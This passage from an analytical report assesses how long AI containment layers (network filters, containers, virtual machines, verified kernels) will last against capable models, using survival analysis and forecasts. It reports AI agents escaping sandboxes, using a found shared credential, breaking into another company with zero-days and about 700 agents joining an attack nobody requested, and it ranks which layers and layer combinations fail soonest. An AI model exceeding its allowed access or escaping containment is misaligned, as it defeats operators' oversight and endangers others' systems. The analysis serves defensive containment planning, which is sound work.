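| Memory-safe languages | Most memory flaws in new code | Old code, sections marked "unsafe", and logic flaws |
| Formally verified kernel | Any departure from the kernel's specification | Hardware flaws, timing leaks, the programs on top, and wrong settings |
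| Hardware memory tagging | Most stray memory accesses | Lucky or leaked tags, unchecked hardware, and logic flaws |

A memory-safe language such as Rust makes the compiler or the running program enforce the checks that C leaves to the programmer. With the 16-byte name buffer, a Rust program would stop before the 40-character name overwrote anything. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe", which low-level software often needs.

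Android is the best large-scale test. Vander Stoep and Rebert report that memory flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Google reduced the share mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. Because flaws concentrate in new code, the total fell faster than the amount of old C and C++. By 2025 the share was below 20%, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). Google had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Its older C and C++ code had roughly 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

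Memory safety doesn't prevent logic flaws, such as one that lets a user read someone else's files. Attackers will probably turn to these as memory flaws become scarcer, just as they turned to use-after-free flaws when stack attacks stopped working.

In formal verification, engineers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in *seL4* (2009). The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. In 2015 professional hackers spent six weeks trying to take control of an unmanned military helicopter whose software included seL4. They failed, even though the organisers had given them access to part of its computer system, as Kevin Hartnett reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). That access resembles an AI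 agent's position inside a sandbox, but the test involved human attackers more than ten years ago.

The original seL4 proof holds only if the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code work correctly, and it doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. The proof also covers only the kernel, so a network filter running on top of seL4 could still have flaws, and the kernel would still enforce a wrong setting that gave an agent internet access.

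Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. The Linux kernel's source has about 40 million lines. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, proving all of it would take some 92,000 person-years, and large programs are usually harder to prove per line than small ones. Models could reduce this work a lot, because a small program can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author. People would still have to decide what the program should do, and proving that it meets the wrong specification would not protect it.

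Hardware memory tagging protects old C and C++ code without a rewrite, so it is the quickest of the three to deploy on machines that support it. Earlier attacks exposed weaknesses in it, and Arm's version can also miss an overflow that stays within one block, because it tags memory in 16-byte blocks.

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 happened because somebody had left an internet connection open, and none of these defences would have stopped an agent from using it. The defences would help most with the sandbox and the virtual machine, the layers that matter once operators have closed the easy routes.

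### Who gains more?

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more, at least for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He began with a maxim from software security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker's model gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit worked, so it can keep trying without supervision. Defenders rarely get such clear feedback, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

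Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails. A bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that autonomous defence isn't ready to rely on and that organisations shouldn't wait for it.

In its annual review, published six weeks later, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". Defenders own or run the systems under attack, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. The two positions are compatible if the advantage is real but few defenders have learned to use it yet. The British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network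 of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks.

Software makers in particular benefit from owning the source code, because they can search it for flaws before release, while attackers can only search afterwards. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read, but its maintainers can still check each change before users get it.

Early access gives defenders another advantage. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while software makers used it to fix their products, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports. If open-weight models follow at least four months behind, as AISI's estimates suggest, vendors have time to find and fix many flaws, and a customer who takes 43 or 87 days to patch can install most of the fixes in time. The head start helps much less with systems that go unpatched for years.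 Defenders also lose it if someone steals the model or a rival developer catches up sooner.

A RUSI commentary suggests that if attackers and defenders end up with similar tools, the advantage might move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. Software flaws would then matter less to the outcome, but few organisations are close to that point.

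Chismon's argument is strongest for ordinary companies, which have old systems and can't tolerate outages. It is weaker for an AI developer containing its own agents, partly because the developer knows where the attacker is. Chismon's blog post also proposes judging an automated defence partly by whether its actions can be undone, and mistakenly stopping a test run usually wastes only some time and computing. A developer can therefore let software shut down a suspicious agent without waiting for a person, while a hospital might not risk disconnecting a suspicious machine.

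### AI-assisted attacks so far

Real attacks rose later than patch volumes did. In early November 2026, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers were using agentic frameworks, software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Developers originally built these frameworks to test defences. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The frameworks are cheap to run with capable open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. They search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts.

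But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the frameworks exploited were new, and that established security practices could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, though future versions may be stealthier.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall, since existing attackers may have switched to AI tools. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. That figure may be too low, because an attack run by a model can look much like one run by a person.

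These attacks provide little evidence about how well mitigations hold against models, because an attacker who finds a forgotten key has no reason to spend money on defeating ASLR. They suggest that cheap labour helps attackers find neglected systems before it helps them break strong defences, at least with the models that criminals can get. The strongest models have already done more in tests, including taking over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network.

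After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. It also warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the agency's advice that organisations should remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)". The agency also advises them to plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

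An organisation that takes the median 43 days to patch would have to work more than 40 times faster to patch within 24 hours. Few will manage that across all their systems, so the advice starts with reducing how many systems are exposed. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, and it considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

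## What do these records imply for how long containment layers will last?

Network filters and containers will probably last days or weeks against a leading model told to attack them, and a well-kept virtual machine will probably last several months. Only an unusually simple barrier is likely to last for years. Agents working on something else would usually take longer to get out. These estimates depend heavily on how fast an attacker's chance of success grows as models improve, which nobody has measured.

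### Which past cases to use

Forecasting how long containment layers will last requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be a useful guide. RAND's collection of zero-day exploits is the largest data set available, but it measures how long attackers' exploits kept working, which is nearly the opposite of how long a defence holds. In a talk on the RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) also warned that the results apply only to similar data sets. The sandbox escapes of 2026 are the closest match, but there are few of them and many came from simple mistakes. The older mitigations have the best-dated history, so they are a reasonable place to start before adjusting the estimate for the 2026 escapes.

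Some of those mitigations have no established bypass in real attacks, so we know only that they have lasted at least this long. RAND had the same difficulty with its vulnerabilities, 40% of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). A fair estimate has to include such cases without counting today as their end.

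Survival analysis is the standard way to handle this. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), which applies it to how long software flaws stay unfixed, defines the survival function *S*(*t*) as the probability that the event hasn't happened by time *t*. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates this function from the share of cases still under observation that fail at each failure time.

Eight of the mitigations described earlier have usable dates. For four of them, the first known bypass in a real attack came 3.7, 4.3, just under 5 and 5.1 years after deployment. The other four have no established case after 1.2, 2.7, 3.2 and 12.1 years. At 3.7 years, one of the five defences still under observation failed, so the estimated chance of survival falls to 80%. The next two failures, one of four remaining defences and then one of three, reduce it to 60% and 40%. The median lifetime is therefore just under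 five years, or 4.3 years if Control Flow Guard, the 12.1-year case, is excluded.

Four failures in about 37 years of combined exposure give a rough hazard rate of 11% a year. This is the chance that an attacker defeats a defence in a given year if it has held until then. The estimate relies on a tiny sample of famous defences, and "not established" may only mean that nobody published the attack.

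The rate is much higher if a published bypass counts as failure. Four of the eight had no published bypass when they shipped, and three of those failed within six months. That makes three failures in about 2.6 years, or 117% a year. A hazard rate can exceed 100% because it counts expected failures and isn't a probability. At this rate, the chance of failing within the first year is 69%.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) gives the formula for converting a chance of failure back into a hazard rate. If the chance of failure over a period *t* is *P*, the hazard rate is −ln(1 − *P*)/*t*. For example, a 20% chance of failure over two years is a hazard rate of about 11% a year.

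The hazard may have risen over time, though. At a steady 11% a year, the chance of seeing no failures in real attacks before 3.7 years would have been only about 6%. Attackers seem to have waited until enough of their targets used a defence to make beating it worthwhile. By contrast, Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 individual flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities and found that the hazard falls as a flaw ages, because attackers move on to newer ones.

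### From calendar time to attacker effort

That waiting is one reason years are a poor unit for measuring how long a layer will last. Data Execution Prevention lasted more than four years before a worm bypassed it, but for most of that time few attackers needed to try. An AI agent may probe its sandbox within minutes of starting work.

The hazard rate depends on the number of serious attempts per year and the chance that each one succeeds. AI models increase the number of attempts as they get cheaper and the chance of success as they get better. When attackers were human, both changed slowly enough that calendar time could be used as a proxy for attackers' effort.

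If 20 experts had each spent 2,000 hours a year attacking Data Execution Prevention over those 4.3 years, they would have worked 172,000 hours in total. During OpenAI's July incident, 1,200 agents exchanged messages. Working around the clock, that many agents would match the experts' total in six days if they were as productive per hour, or in two months if they were a tenth as productive. The number of experts is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how the same defence could last weeks instead of years.

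In a similar real case, GPT-6 Astra attacked a browser for 41 hours with up to 64 assistants. That is at most about 2,600 hours of work, or about 16 months for one person working full time.

Hours are still an imperfect unit, because once a model stops making progress, running more copies of it adds almost nothing until a better model is available.

### An illustration with a rising hazard

If a layer starts with a hazard rate of 5% a year, about half the historical rate for mitigations in real attacks, and that rate never changes, its median life is ln 2 / 0.05, or about 13.9 years.

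Now let the hazard double at regular intervals as models improve. If *h*₀ is the starting rate and *D* is the doubling time, the cumulative hazard by time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = (*h*₀ × *D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

and the chance that the layer still holds is e^(−*H*(*t*)). The median is the time at which *H* reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The two doubling times below are AISI's estimates for the length of hacking task that models can complete.

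| Hazard rate | Holds after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% a year | 95% | 90% | 86% | 13.9 years |
| Starts at 5%, doubles every 8 months | 92% | 71% | 35% | 32 months |
| Starts at 5%, doubles every 4.7 months | 87% | 39% | Under 1% | 22 months |

The three cases look much alike in the first year, so an operator whose sandbox has held for twelve months has learned very little about which one applies.

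A stronger barrier also adds less time when the hazard is rising. With a constant hazard, cutting the starting rate from 5% to 1% makes the layer last five times as long. If the hazard doubles every 8 months, the same cut adds only about 18 months, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, the cut adds about 11.

The weakest step in the illustration is the assumption that hazard grows in proportion to task length. Nobody has shown that a model able to do tasks twice as long is twice as likely to break a given sandbox. The two medians would be 49 and 35 months if the hazard grew only with the square root of task length, and 20 and 13 months if it grew with the square.

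Researchers trying to link test scores to real risk have also had to rely on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would raise the expected losses from various attacks, first with the best models of the time and then with models that had mastered the benchmarks. Their estimates rose with capability. But in explaining their estimates for attacks on large infrastructure, the experts consistently said that AI couldn't yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits. That assessment was out of date within about four months of publication, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

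Smooth doubling is also a simplification. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016), which models when websites get hacked, assumes that attackers' behaviour changes in jumps, such as when a new flaw becomes known. AI capability also jumps, because developers release models one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy test network, but its successor did in every completed run. If a layer's hazard stayed at 5% for a year and a new model then raised it to 100%, the median life would be about 20 months, and the operator would see no sign of the coming jump in the first year's record.

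### Adding layers

Adding a second layer can make containment much safer or less safe, depending on how the layers are arranged. If an agent has to get through both to escape, containment fails only when both fail, so we multiply their chances of failure. If getting through either one is enough, both must hold, so we multiply their chances of survival.

In the 8-month case, each layer has a 71% chance of lasting two years. If an agent must break through two such layers to escape, and the layers fail independently, the chance that they hold for two years is 92%. If breaking either layer is enough, the chance is only 51%. The second case applies to a virtual machine and the proxy that connects it to the internet, since an agent that fools the proxy doesn't need to break the virtual machine. Most of the escapes of 2026 happened this way.

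Even layers in sequence add limited time. With the hazard doubling every 8 months, a second independent layer of equal strength extends the median lifetime from 32 months to 38, and a third extends it to 41. The hazards of all the layers rise together, so by the time one is likely to fail, the others are too.

Shared components remove most of the remaining benefit of a second layer. The next table shows the same two layers in sequence, assuming that part of each layer's hazard comes from a component they share, such as a kernel.

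| Share of each layer's hazard that comes from the shared component | Chance that both fail within two years |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 24% |
| All of it | 29%, the same as for one layer |

When 80% of the hazard is shared, the second layer provides less than a quarter of the benefit of an independent one. A shared credential also reduces the benefit, because an agent that finds it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, gets through every layer that accepts it. An administrator who configures both the sandbox and the firewall can make the same mistaken assumption in both.

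Shaffer and Voicu point out that assuming independence can also exaggerate risk. If 15 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26% when the flaws are independent. But if all 15 are in one web framework and tend to be exploited together, the chance may be close to 2%. Shared components therefore make escape less likely than independence would imply when an attacker needs only one of several exits, but more likely when the attacker must get through every layer.

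Better models create another kind of dependence between layers. Two layers that share no code, keys or staff may still fail in the same month because the same new model can break both.

### What repair buys

During the three years, operators can patch a layer, replace it with a different design or move it to simpler software. In the model, each of these changes lowers the hazard, which then starts growing again. The table shows the median life of the 5% layer under three policies.

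| Yearly repair | Hazard doubles every 8 months | Hazard doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 months | 22 months |
| Cuts the hazard in half | 51 months | 27 months |
| Returns the hazard to 5% | 95 months | 61 months |

The last row is very demanding because the repair has to cancel the whole effect of better models, which after a year would have raised the hazard to 2.8 times its starting level in the slower case and 5.9 times in the faster one. Patching alone probably wouldn't do that, because a patch removes a known flaw but doesn't make the attacker less skilled at finding the next. Replacing a large component with a small one, or removing a service altogether, is more likely to work.

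Most organisations would struggle even with the middle row. According to Shaffer and Voicu, organisations have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their vulnerabilities each month. At those rates, it takes between two and ten months to fix half a batch of vulnerabilities. AI developers can make repairs much faster, but fast repairs can be incomplete, as OpenAI found in July and again in September.

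### Published forecasts and how earlier ones did

None of the main published forecasts asks how long a sandbox will hold, but several cover AI and hacking more generally.

The NCSC expects a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It calls this "highly likely", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a chance of roughly 80–90%. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the same level of confidence that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking by then. The agency also thinks attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, as reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. (RUSI is a British defence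 think tank.)

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at one in four, which implies roughly 16% overall for the experts. Cyberattacks were among the causes they mentioned most often.

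The same experts expected reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The second figure is 52% higher, which is a small increase compared with that of a hazard that doubles every few months. Much of that money is lost to fraud, which doesn't depend on breaking software, but the forecasts still suggest that damage can grow much more slowly than capability.

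NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) judged that more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025 and that exploit development would keep relying on human experts in the near term. That seems to have been right, since AISI didn't test a model that could complete expert-level hacking tasks until 2025.

The agency's next assessment did less well. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using zero-days, with no human directing them. The forecast covered only what hostile groups would develop, so it may still be correct in that narrower sense. "Unlikely" also means roughly 25–35% on the agency's scale, so one surprise doesn't prove the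 estimate wrong. The NCSC also warned in the assessment that "technical surprise is likely."

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, many of them interested in AI safety and expecting fast progress. They predicted several AI benchmarks well but badly underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks. The best score was 35% when they answered. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%, so they predicted a little over half of the rise. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's staff, who are known for predicting very rapid AI progress, did better than most on this question.

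An older forecasting tournament had a similar result outside hacking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts had given probabilities of 21–44% to the scores language models later achieved on three general benchmarks, while superforecasters had given only 7–20%.

Forecasting sites provide a few more cases. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question on disruptive attacks against critical infrastructure in G20 countries. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) had only one forecaster, so its result is anecdotal.

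| Forecast made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster from an AI cyberattack before 2025 | Did not happen |
| January 2024 | Advanced uses of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025 | Roughly correct |
| About the start of 2025 | Best Cybench score of 62% by the end of the year | 82% |
| About the start of 2025 | 60% chance that OpenAI raises its cyber risk rating from low to medium in 2025 | Happened |
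| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Happened in July 2026, by accident |
| From July 2025 | OpenAI reports its first "Critical" cyber rating in April 2027 | September 2026 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 4% chance of a qualifying attack on G20 infrastructure by July 2026 | Did not happen |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly models would become more capable, but so far they have been right to expect few disasters. The fact that two low-probability events didn't happen is weak evidence of skill, since a forecast of 15% would have looked fine too. The capability errors matter more for containment, and they suggest leaning towards the shorter end of any range of estimates for how long a layer will last.

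### Objections to extrapolating

Past mitigations may be the wrong comparison for containment layers. Microsoft left gaps in Data Execution Prevention so that old software would keep running, but an AI developer that controls its own machines has less need for such compromises. That should make containment layers last longer than past mitigations did. However, the developer also gives a capable agent an account inside the machine, a large computing budget and sometimes a library of hacking tasks to practise on. OpenAI's short-lived repairs suggest that, at least in 2026, these disadvantages outweighed the benefit of controlling the machines.

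Another objection is that benchmark results may not carry over to real deployments. Help Net Security reports that AISI said its results don't show how models will perform "against defended enterprise systems". Real attackers still mostly do without clever exploits. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with an exposed application or remote service, phishing, or a misused account. Figures on attackers' use of AI don't settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a trend in attacks may have causes unrelated to AI. It also says that tests can understate what models can do, and that outsiders have reportedly found capabilities in some models that testers missed before release.

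This objection is a good reason not to apply the worked illustration to an ordinary company, but it is weaker for AI containment, because a developer's test environment is itself a deployment. The escapes at OpenAI, for example, happened on the company's working research systems.

Progress may slow, but it would have to slow soon to make much difference, because the first few doublings shorten the median life the most. If the 5% hazard doubled twice, 8 months apart, and then stayed at 20% a year, the median life would be 49 months instead of 32. If it stopped after three doublings, the median would be 35 months. Both are far below the 13.9 years that a constant 5% hazard would give. AISI has said that its trends report isn't a forecast, and growth may not continue at either of its two doubling times. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above the trend, so no slowdown is visible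 yet.

Finally, a contained model may never attack. This argument was stronger in late 2025, when AISI reported no evidence that models spontaneously tried to copy themselves or hide their abilities in tests, though neither is the same as escaping. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for.

The objection is still right that motive matters. OpenAI saw a hundredfold drop in attacks under different instructions and software. If the hazard of the 5% layer fell by as much, the median would rise by about 52 months in the 8-month case and 31 months in the other. A second layer of equal strength adds only about six months in the 8-month case. Removing impossible tasks and rewards for cheating may therefore help more than adding another sandbox, but the benefit is harder to verify because agents that behave well in a test may behave differently in training.

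### Estimates by type of layer

Each range below estimates how long a layer that is fully patched and correctly configured in December 2026 will last before a leading model first gets past it. The ranges assume that the operator keeps installing patches but doesn't redesign the layer. The chance that the layer has failed is about one in four by the lower figure and about three in four by the upper figure.

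| Layer | Model told to attack it | Agents working on something else | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter or proxy | 1 day to 1 month | 1–12 months | About as complex as those that failed in 2026 |
| Process sandbox or container | 1 day to 2 months | 2–18 months | Shares an ordinary kernel with the host |
| Virtual machine with no network connection | 2–12 months | 1–5 years | The operator has fixed all the escapes known so far |
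| Two independent layers in sequence, each as strong as that virtual machine | 5–18 months | 1.5–6 years | No shared kernel, key or administrator |
| Small, formally verified kernel with no network connection | 1.5–10 years | More than 3 years | The settings and hardware are sound |

The first two rows are judgements based on a few cases. OpenAI's repaired network controls lasted about three days and then about a month against agents that nobody had told to escape. Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours when its testers asked it to.

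The virtual machine figures come from the rising-hazard formula, with some allowance for error. The assumed starting hazard is about 100% a year for a model ordered to attack, because OpenAI's red-teaming agents had already found escapes from hardened virtual machines by October. For agents doing other work, it is 1–10% a year, on the assumption that they make 10 to 100 times fewer serious attempts. An operator running very large numbers of agents on hard hacking tasks should expect results closer to the first column.

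The verified kernel has the widest range because it has hardly been tested against models. Its lower end assumes that the hazard starts at 5% and keeps doubling. The upper end assumes that most of the remaining risk comes from wrong settings, faulty hardware and human error, which may not grow as fast as models' hacking skills.

These figures apply to the strongest models. If the recent gap persists, open-weight models will reach the same point about 4 to 7 months later. A set-up with several exits lasts no longer than its weakest one, so a virtual machine that reaches the internet through a proxy belongs in the first row of the table rather than the third.
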